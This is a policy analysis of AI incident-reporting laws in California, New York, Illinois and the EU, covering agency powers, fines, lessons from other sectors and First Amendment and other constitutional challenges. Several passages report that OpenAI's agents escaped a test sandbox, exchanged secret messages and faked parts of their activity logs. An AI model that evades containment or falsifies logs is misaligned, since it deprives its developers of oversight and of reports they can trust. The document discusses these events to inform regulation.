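California and the EU already receive reports from frontier developers. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so officials there have no mandatory reports to read yet and cannot yet fine anyone under those laws. All four jurisdictions require similar documents but give the recipients different powers.

| Recipient | Powers after a report arrives | Staff and money | Access under public-records law | What it must publish |
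|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: Cal OES and attorney general | Cal OES reviews and shares reports; attorney general can subpoena and sue | State and federal funds; no public figure for AI work | Incident reports and internal-use summaries exempt | Anonymized incident report every year from January 1, 2027 |
| New York: AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Office makes rules and enforces some provisions; attorney general sues | Large developers pay its costs; no public staffing figure | Internal-use summaries confidential | Annual report from 2028 |
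| Illinois: emergency management agency and attorney general | Agency collects reports; attorney general sues | Fees from developers; no public staffing figure | Unredacted reports exempt | Annual report from January 1, 2029 |
| EU: AI Office | Office can demand documents and test models; Commission can order changes and impose fines | EU budget; more than 125 staff for all its work | Confidential, with exceptions | List of systemic-risk models; no duty to publish incident reports |

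### A report's path in California

Developers and members of the public file reports through the same confidential portal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page places the portal with the state's cybersecurity unit. This placement suits reports of stolen model weights better than reports of a model that helped someone make a pathogen. The page lists what people can file but gives no severity scale or examples, so a company has to judge for itself whether an event qualifies.

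Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public. It is a large agency that spends most of its effort on wildfires, earthquakes and disaster grants. According to the California State Senate, the governor's budget for 2026-27 gave the agency 1,914 positions and $3 billion, nearly three-quarters of which was federal money. No published figure shows how many of its staff work on AI. It employs at least one AI specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study of SB 53 while at Oxford.

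The Hugging Face breach shows how hard the first judgment can be. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, reported that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Those findings are directly relevant to SB 53's clause about models that deceive their developers. Snow may still have been right, because the clause also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But he gave the office's view before the evidence of deception was public.

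KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. Their reading fits the statute's wording better, though they still doubt that the breach met the clause's requirement of greater catastrophic risk.

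Even a report that qualifies may give officials little information, because SB 53 requires only a few basic facts. Arnold and Llerena list what those facts would leave out in the Hugging Face case, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen earlier warnings. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand this information.

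California's attorney general can demand the reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the breach in August. On September 29, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena seeks details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

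A subpoena can reach matters that a voluntary inquiry cannot. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. A prosecutor would most want to know how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how the company had responded, which the researchers had agreed not to investigate, according to Mission Local.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use summaries. Those summaries could contain early signs of deception or of rapid progress in AI research, and federal agencies are better equipped than a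 state emergency office to assess a national security threat.

Cal OES could also receive fewer reports if it designates federal rules or guidance as a substitute for its own incident reporting. Under the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, the federal standard need not require any report to California. A developer could then comply by notifying only the federal government, and Cal OES would depend on federal officials to share the information.

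### What the public can see

The public cannot use California's records law to obtain the incident reports, CalMatters (2025) noted shortly before SB 53 took effect. KQED contrasts this with the state's data-breach law, which requires a hacked company to tell the people whose data it lost. Under SB 53, a frontier developer reports to the state, which decides how much to reveal.

The main exception is Cal OES's annual report. The first is due by January 1, 2027, according to the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the State of California's register of agency reports. The report will cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, in anonymized and aggregated form. Removing names may not hide much in an industry this small. If a company lost control of a model in a distinctive way, competitors and journalists could probably identify the company from a single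 sentence. Cal OES may therefore have to choose between revealing the company and omitting the useful details.

The first edition could also be nearly empty, because the best-known incidents of 2026 did not meet the state's threshold. It will have substance only if companies reported others that the public has not heard about. Cal OES has not published a count. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

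By early December, no fine under SB 53 had become public. The state's public actions were mainly the OpenAI investigation, the subpoena and a set of proposals to strengthen the law. The Midas Project's February complaint, which Fortune (2026) reported and OpenAI disputes, had not led to a public lawsuit.

### What California still has to decide

The choices that Singer and colleagues identify in the Carnegie study include which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. Of these three, California's agencies have the most direct control over how to sort incident information.

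The Legislature wrote the coverage thresholds into SB 53, and Cal OES cannot change them. But officials must decide how to handle a company that appears to have crossed the compute threshold and has filed nothing. They could wait for a complaint, or they could write to every developer with a large enough computing cluster and ask whether it has crossed the threshold. Writing to developers would take little staff time, since only a handful of companies train models at that scale.

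A more detailed framework gives outside experts more to criticize, but it may also expose security measures. Cal OES cannot set the level of detail by rule, but the attorney general's choice of cases could have a similar effect, because companies would learn which vague passages the state was willing to challenge.

A workable triage system would assess urgency and importance separately. If a developer reports stolen model weights, the agency should call federal investigators the same day, even if nobody yet knows who took them. A report that a model hid its actions from its developer during an internal project may not need an emergency response, but specialists should examine the case closely because other companies' models might do the same. A clerk with a severity checklist could handle the first report, but the second needs someone who can read a technical account and notice what is missing.

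Governor Newsom wants to change both the law and how it is administered. His September order revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). On November 18 his government published recommendations based on that order. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes these recommendations. They call for the state to set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and widen incident reporting. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

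The shutdown power would fill a gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation had pointed out a year earlier. SB 53 gives no official special authority to act if a report shows that a catastrophe is imminent. But officials would need good judgment to use a power to shut down a model within hours, because a mistaken order could interrupt services that hospitals or utilities depend on. Newsom has signed two laws that might supply some of the expertise they need. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the Legislature will decide what happens to the proposals that are not yet law.

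OpenAI, which opposed the vetoed bill, now supports a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A Cal OES spokesperson was more cautious, telling Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend companies to report every security breach involving an AI developer. That describes the present law fairly but gives little guidance on which cybersecurity incidents companies must report.

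### New York and Illinois

Of the three states, New York is best equipped to improve the reports it receives. Its office answers to the superintendent of financial services and can adopt rules to carry out the act, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI. The office could use those rules to ask the follow-up questions that California's form omits. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the act leaves the office unnamed but lets it enforce certain provisions itself.

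The department that houses the office has enforced a cybersecurity regulation on banks and insurers since 2017, including a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its staff are used to questioning reluctant companies, but they know less about neural networks than about banks. Charging developers for the office's costs should help it hire specialists without competing for money in the state budget, though state salaries will still be far below what developers pay.

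Illinois has given the work to its emergency management agency, which must build a new regulatory function, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Developers pay regulatory fees, according to the law firm MS Law Group. The agency's first annual report is due two years after incident reporting begins, so the public might not learn about a January 2027 incident until 2029.

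The bill's sponsor says in an account published by the Illinois Senate Democrats that incident reports go to the attorney general as well as the agency. This saves time if the state needs to act. It also means that the official who can sue the company receives its first description of a failure before its engineers have finished investigating, so lawyers will probably keep those first reports short.

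### The EU's powers since August 2026

The AI Office can do much more with a report than any of the states can. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The office can ask a provider for documents and other information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to test it.

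After that, the Commission can require a provider to comply with the act or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it from the EU market. Providers can offer binding commitments to avoid a formal order. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking its duties, giving misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

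The office needs expert staff to use these powers, but its more than 125 employees work on policy, research funding and legal matters as well as model safety. It can also draw on the act's scientific panel, whose alerts can start an investigation. The act protects trade secrets in the information the office receives, and EU rules on access to documents let officials withhold papers if releasing them would harm commercial interests or a continuing investigation.

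OpenAI's notice about the Hugging Face breach gave European authorities an early case to examine. The most likely first step is a request for documents, which the act does not require the office to announce. A fine would take longer. The Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against the social network X, in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. At that pace, a case opened in August 2026 would end in the summer of 2028.

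Information collected by the EU could also help American officials. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have signed confidentiality agreements. A US federal agency with such an agreement might learn more about an American model from the EU than from the model's developer.

### Fines and company revenue

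California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Lawmakers had considered $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. New York's 2025 bill allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Hochul announced reductions to $1 million and $3 million, according to Mondaq.

The EU's maximum for general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

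| Company | Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest "large" developer under state law | $500 million | 0.2% | €15 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $13 billion | 0.008% | About $390 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent, 2025 | About $400 billion | 0.00025% | About $12 billion |

OpenAI earned $1 million about every 40 minutes in 2025, and Alphabet earned that much in under 90 seconds. Delaying a major release by a week to finish an assessment could cost either company far more than one state fine. The attorney general could allege many violations, for instance by counting each missing report separately, but a court would have to agree to that count.

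State fines are therefore too small to deter a large developer that cares only about money. An investigation can still hurt the developer by taking up executives' time, producing documents that other plaintiffs may obtain, and worrying customers and investors. This happens only if the attorney general opens cases, so the office's staff and priorities matter more than the maximum fine.

### Lessons from cyber, medical device and aviation reporting

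When a legislature leaves the main definitions to an agency, reporting can be delayed for years, as it has been under CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. Congress passed it in March 2022. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for a final version and moved the target to May 2026. Companies do not have to report under the law until a final rule takes effect. CISA had estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations, produce some 210,000 reports over 11 years and cost $2.6 billion, so it had many people to consult and many overlapping rules to reconcile.

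For SB 53, by contrast, the Legislature wrote the definitions into the statute, and the duty to report began about three months after Newsom signed it. But the definition of a reportable incident was narrow, and Cal OES could not widen it to cover the summer's incidents. With so few companies to consult, an AI agency should be able to write a rule much faster than CISA did. New York's statute has a definition that applies from the start and lets the office add reporting requirements. This looks like the best compromise, if the office uses that power.

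Many medical device problems have gone unreported or been kept from the public. In 1986 the Government Accountability Office found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and were less likely to report the more serious ones. Congress made hospitals report deaths and serious injuries in 1990. The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year, but it has had trouble making them useful. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had reported 1.1 million incidents since 2016 under a program that kept them out of the public database. The FDA then ended the program and released more than five million old records.

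AI developers also have an incentive to stay silent, and they may have more opportunity to do so. A patient, surgeon or hospital can notice that a device has failed even if its maker says nothing, but there may be no outside witness when a model misbehaves inside a developer's own network. KQED points out that a company's silence about escapes does not show that none occurred. However, an agency overseeing AI will not have to search millions of records for a pattern, so it could ask detailed questions about every serious report.

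Aviation has the most successful confidential system. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier after misreading similar instructions. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting program the next year, and NASA took it over in 1976 because pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA has since received more than two million reports. Analysts with aviation experience read them and issue alerts to the industry.

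A reporting system for AI could copy aviation's separation between the people who learn from reports and those who punish. California and Illinois have done the opposite by giving their attorneys general access to incident reports. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because a report about an agent that broke out of a particular kind of test might fit only one company, while a report about a confusing runway sign could come from any of thousands of pilots. Pilots also report their own mistakes to protect their licenses, whereas a company would be reporting the work of hundreds of employees and considering investors and possible lawsuits.

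### Whether a report needs an expert reader

Critics of reporting laws say that a report is useless if nobody understands it. Arnold and Llerena argue that most of the cost to society comes from writing the report, and that society gets little in return if the report then sits in a state agency with limited authority. On this view, Cal OES should have hired a technical team before it opened a reporting portal.

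Defenders reply that a reporting duty changes what companies do before anyone reads the reports. To file on time, a developer needs logs, somebody to check them and an executive responsible for deciding what qualifies. Other fields offer some evidence for this effect. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that state laws requiring notice of data breaches reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6%, although few recipients of the notices were security experts.

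That evidence supports publishing reports more than filing them confidentially. Companies had to tell their customers about data breaches, so they could lose business over a breach. Customers may never see an incident report filed with Cal OES. The steps OpenAI took after the Hugging Face breach are also poor evidence for the state's law, because Hugging Face itself detected the attack and made it public.

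A badly designed reporting duty can make companies behave worse. Arnold and Llerena note that if a company must report only the risk assessments it performs, and the law sets no minimum, the company has a reason to perform fewer. SB 53's internal-use summaries have this weakness. The critics are therefore mostly right about confidential reports, which are useful only if the reader can notice a missing test or an implausible answer. They are less persuasive about published frameworks, because researchers, journalists and rival companies can read those without waiting for the state.

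Employees can partly make up for the shortage of expert officials. A safety engineer knows whether a report to Cal OES is complete, but an outsider may not be able to tell. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief directors on the reports every quarter, which makes it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know.

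The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them, according to the Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. California's general labor law already protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, so "illusion" is too strong. But a dangerous AI event may break no law, so a programmer outside the safety team who saw a model escape a test without hurting anyone might not qualify for protection under either statute.

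Whistleblower protection varies across the other laws. Illinois requires it for employees who raise safety concerns. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees have to rely on the state's general labor law. The EU opened a confidential channel to the AI Office in November 2025, and its wider whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Starting January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized annual reports on whistleblower disclosures, according to the National Law Review. Those reports should give the first indication of whether AI company employees are using the protection.

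## Constitutional challenges to state reporting laws

By early December 2026, no suit against California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 had been publicly reported, though a suit can go unreported for some time after it is filed. In July, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* described how a suit over a different California statute could threaten the three laws, but mentioned no suit against the laws themselves.

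Developers have had little reason to challenge these laws in court quickly. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and New York opened its registration portal for large developers only on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California has not publicly fined anyone under SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. A company that sued would also invite questions about what it did not want to report.

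Elon Musk's xAI has been more willing to sue. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, a law on training data. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over that state's AI Act (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026), and the Justice Department joined that case against the state two weeks later (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Neither law is aimed at frontier models, but the California case tests most of the arguments a developer would use against SB 53.

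### When a state can compel disclosure

The First Amendment protects the right of both people and companies not to speak. Courts use three tests for laws that make a company say something, and the outcome often depends on which test the court applies.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate the content of speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
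| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service | The disclosure is reasonably related to a proper state interest and not unduly burdensome |

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require the lawyer to disclose that fact, because a seller has little constitutional interest in keeping accurate information from customers.

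*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion was a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centers to disclose in their advertisements that they had no license. The court found that requirement unduly burdensome even under *Zauderer*, partly because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm. The majority said it did not question the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

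Lower courts have had to decide what counts as factual and uncontroversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a Berkeley notice about cellphone radiation under *Zauderer* and held that the test is not limited to preventing deception. In 2023, the same court refused to apply the test to a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators did not agree that the chemical causes cancer. Experts also disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, so a law that made every developer print the same warning about extinction would probably fail. Under SB 53, each company describes its own tests and conclusions instead of printing a prescribed message.

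### Two Ninth Circuit rulings against California

The Ninth Circuit decided two cases in the summer of 2024 that a challenger to SB 53 would rely on heavily. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Musk's social media company challenged AB 587, which required large platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and on how they moderated each one. The attorney general then published the reports.

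The district court upheld AB 587 under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a platform's account of what it considers hate speech is an opinion on a political controversy, not commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had less intrusive options, such as asking whether a platform moderated a category without making it define the category publicly. In February 2025, California settled the case and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

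*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law on children's online safety. Before launching a service that children were likely to use, a business had to write an assessment of the risks to them, including exposure to harmful content, and plan how to reduce those risks. The attorney general could demand the assessment but had to keep it confidential. The Ninth Circuit held that confidentiality did not remove the First Amendment problem, because the business still had to form and write down an opinion about which content might harm a child. The court reasoned that the law therefore used companies to censor speech on the state's behalf.

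The Ninth Circuit sent the rest of the case back to the trial judge, who blocked the law again in the *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). But the appeals court had also written that a duty to measure certain risks and disclose them to the government might not create a problem. It objected to this law because the risk in question was that children would see speech the state disliked. This passage is the best support the Ninth Circuit has given SB 53, which deals with the risks of mass casualties and billion-dollar losses.

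A challenger could answer that some of a model's dangers also consist of speech. For example, SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk that a model will explain how to make a pathogen, and that explanation would be text. California's reply is that the statute covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and excludes information that is publicly available in similar form. The law does not require companies to give their views on extremism, disinformation or any other political category.

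### xAI's suit over training data

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the data, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the law took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers models released since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic published disclosures.

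xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in federal court in Los Angeles on December 29, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the statute as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against it during the case.

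Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction in early March 2026. The ruling decided only whether xAI was likely to win, and on a thin record:

| Issue | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | For xAI | The company had enough at stake to sue |
| Trade secrets | Against xAI at this stage | The company described its secrets only in general terms |
| Compelled speech | Against xAI at this stage | The law probably concerns commercial speech, and xAI had not shown that it would fail intermediate scrutiny |
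| Vagueness | Against xAI at this stage | The statute lists the topics a summary must cover |

Bernal accepted that training data could qualify as a trade secret. But he objected that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" did not show how its data differed from its competitors', according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*. To support its claim, xAI would have to tell the court more about the data it wants to keep secret, though it could ask to do so under seal.

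The speech ruling matters most for other reporting laws. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of it. xAI argued that California wanted to influence what xAI's chatbot said by exposing biased training data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model had been trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. Because the disclosures helped people choose a product, they were commercial speech even though they were not advertisements.

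Bernal then chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. That choice is open to question, since the Ninth Circuit had already extended *Zauderer* to other interests in the Berkeley case. It also left California with a weaker win. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of success, and that later evidence might show the summaries are of little use to consumers.

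xAI appealed on March 17 and filed its opening brief on May 15, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a case page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law. California's answer, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports, rests on the public's interest in transparency. On July 22, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and 28 scholars and groups filed a supporting brief (2026). The center expected a decision by the end of the year, and the appeal appears to be still pending.

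xAI wants strict scrutiny, and Transformer reports that California and its supporters want the most lenient test. If xAI won on trade secrets or vagueness, the ruling would probably do little damage to SB 53, which has different wording and lets companies redact secrets. A ruling that any disclosure outside an advertisement gets strict scrutiny would be far more harmful. It would bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, which answer to other appeals courts, so Transformer's headline about killing "all" transparency laws would come true only if those courts or the Supreme Court agreed.

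So far, district courts have been receptive to AI disclosure laws. A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed a First Amendment challenge to a New York law that makes businesses tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* describes an emerging consensus in this ruling and Bernal's. Two trial court decisions are weak evidence of a consensus, and a requirement to post a one-sentence price notice is much easier to defend than a requirement to write at length about catastrophic risk.

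### Whether a risk assessment is fact or opinion

A frontier developer's report mixes facts and opinions. Suppose a company reports that 50 of 100 novices completed a laboratory task with the model's help, compared with 30 of 100 without it. Those results are facts, even if another researcher would have designed the test differently. If the company adds that the model gives "significant" help to would-be attackers, it is interpreting the facts. If it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, it is making a value judgment.

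SB 53's transparency report and safety framework require all of these to some degree. The state could argue that the law only requires a company to describe its methods, and that whether the company uses a certain threshold is a fact, even if choosing that threshold took judgment. But the same argument failed for AB 587, which also required platforms to describe policies they already had.

The two laws differ mostly in subject. A developer that measures a model's ability to design a virus is assessing the safety of a product, not taking a side in a political argument as a platform does when it defines extremism. Securities law has long required companies to describe the main risks to their business, which also involves prediction and judgment. However, in a 2015 case about minerals from war zones, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that made manufacturers declare that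 certain products had "not been found to be" conflict-free. The court objected that the rule made companies confess to moral responsibility for a war. A law that made a developer call its model "unsafe" could meet the same objection.

Two California climate laws offer a close comparison. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires them to describe their financial risks from climate change. The US District Court for the Central District of California left both in place in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended the risk law while it considered the appeal but let the emissions law go ahead. The Ninth Circuit gave no reasons, so its order is not a precedent, but it fits the idea that judges are more comfortable with measurements than with narratives about risk.

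Courts can also block requirements to publish numbers. In a different NetChoice suit, a federal judge in San Jose in 2024 blocked a requirement that social media companies publish how many minors used their services, because he saw no reason why publishing the number would reduce harm to children. A state therefore has to explain what each disclosure is for.

SB 53 might survive even strict scrutiny. The state clearly has a compelling interest in preventing an attack that kills hundreds of people, and it can now cite real escapes by AI agents, whereas a year ago it would have had to rely mainly on forecasts. It would have more difficulty showing that it could not get the same protection with less compelled speech. A court might accept that the state needs test results but not that the company must publish its philosophy of risk.

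### Confidential reports

California can distinguish a confidential report from a published one, but under *NetChoice* it cannot argue that the First Amendment does not apply at all. The state also cannot defend a confidential report as commercial speech, as it can a published document. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a commercial speech law because it informs customers, and customers do not read confidential reports to Cal OES.

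Secrecy helps the state in other respects. A company that files privately doesn't have to present the state's chosen topics to its customers, and courts have long allowed governments to collect tax returns, accident reports and other factual filings. The few basic facts in an SB 53 incident report would be hard to call an opinion. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are more open to challenge, because they require judgments like those in a framework.

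How an agency uses the information it collects can count against a reporting law in court. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities confidentially give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The trial court had found that investigators almost never used the lists to start an investigation, and that the office had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The case concerned donors' freedom of association, and an AI developer has no comparable claim. But a challenger would certainly ask Cal OES how often anyone had read the quarterly summaries and what officials had done as a result.

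### Models built in other states

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Critics of state AI laws often argue that California is setting rules for the whole country.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it hard to defeat a state reporting law by arguing that it controls business outside the state. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law treated them and Californian farmers alike, but argued that a state may not control what happens outside its borders. The Supreme Court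 rejected any such general rule, since many ordinary state laws affect how people in other states do business.

The producers also lost under an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which forbids burdens that are "clearly excessive" compared with a law's local benefits. Three of the justices who ruled against them thought judges could not or should not weigh animal welfare against farmers' costs. Four others would have let the producers try to prove their case, and six agreed that courts can still weigh burdens against benefits. A developer could therefore still challenge SB 53 under the *Pike* test.

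A dormant Commerce Clause challenge to the state reporting laws would probably fail. The laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and courts give great weight to public safety, which is one of the laws' benefits. The costs are small for the large developers they cover. The federal Bureau of Industry and Security expected only a small burden from the reports it proposed to require. The frameworks and audits would take longer, but even several full-time employees would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

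Differences among the states' reporting laws don't amount to a conflict. A company that reports within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Two states' laws would conflict if one required a company to publish something that the other required it to keep secret.

A narrower version of the argument is stronger, because the court in *Ross* left room to challenge a law that directly regulates transactions wholly in other states. SB 53 has no clause limiting it to models with a connection to California, so a developer with no office, customers or users in the state would have a good defense if the attorney general tried to enforce the law against it. This defense would not help the most important developers, because they work or sell in California. New York's law avoids the problem because it has a territorial limit.

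The shutdown power that Governor Newsom's administration has proposed would raise a harder constitutional question than reporting does. Filing a report does not affect out-of-state customers, but a California order to shut down a model could cut off a hospital in Ohio that uses it.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires federal and state governments to pay for private property they take. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data to get its pesticides approved, and objected when the agency disclosed the data and used them to evaluate competitors' products.

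The outcome depended on whether federal law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto filed the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law did so for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee for data it filed outside that period. After 1978, it knew which data the agency could disclose and chose to file them anyway in return for permission to sell a pesticide.

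A state could make the same argument about an AI company that releases a model knowing about the reporting law. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that the right to sell raisins is not a special benefit the government can trade for a company's property. A chatbot is more like raisins in this respect than like a dangerous pesticide, so the state shouldn't rely on this defense. Tobacco companies won a similar case in 2002, when the federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

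xAI's property claim against AB 2013 would not transfer well to SB 53, mainly because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from anything they publish, while AB 2013 has no such exception. The level of detail also matters. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the research institute LawAI, explains that a company can more easily claim secrecy for a specific recipe than for general information, which gives competitors less to copy. A summary of what a company tested is closer to general information, while an exact description of its safeguards could be a trade secret.

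Confidential filings raise a takings issue only if officials publish the material or pass it to someone who does. Bot Mutiny reports that New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public records law. If a legislature later published old reports, companies could argue under *Monsanto* that they had filed them in reliance on the earlier guarantee of confidentiality. But the usual remedy for a taking is money, so the claim is a poor way to block a reporting law before it takes effect.

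### Demands for records

The Fourth Amendment protects companies from unreasonable searches, and a demand for documents can count as a search, but the protection against official requests for information is modest. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency may demand records if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. In 1974, the Supreme Court also upheld a law that made banks report large cash transactions. A corporation cannot refuse to answer on the ground that its answer might incriminate it, because only individuals have the privilege against self-incrimination.

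A company has a right to object before the state punishes it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot and arrest owners who refused, because the owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first. In 2019, a federal judge in Manhattan relied on similar principles to block a New York City law requiring Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on nearly all their local listings every month, without any suspicion about a particular host.

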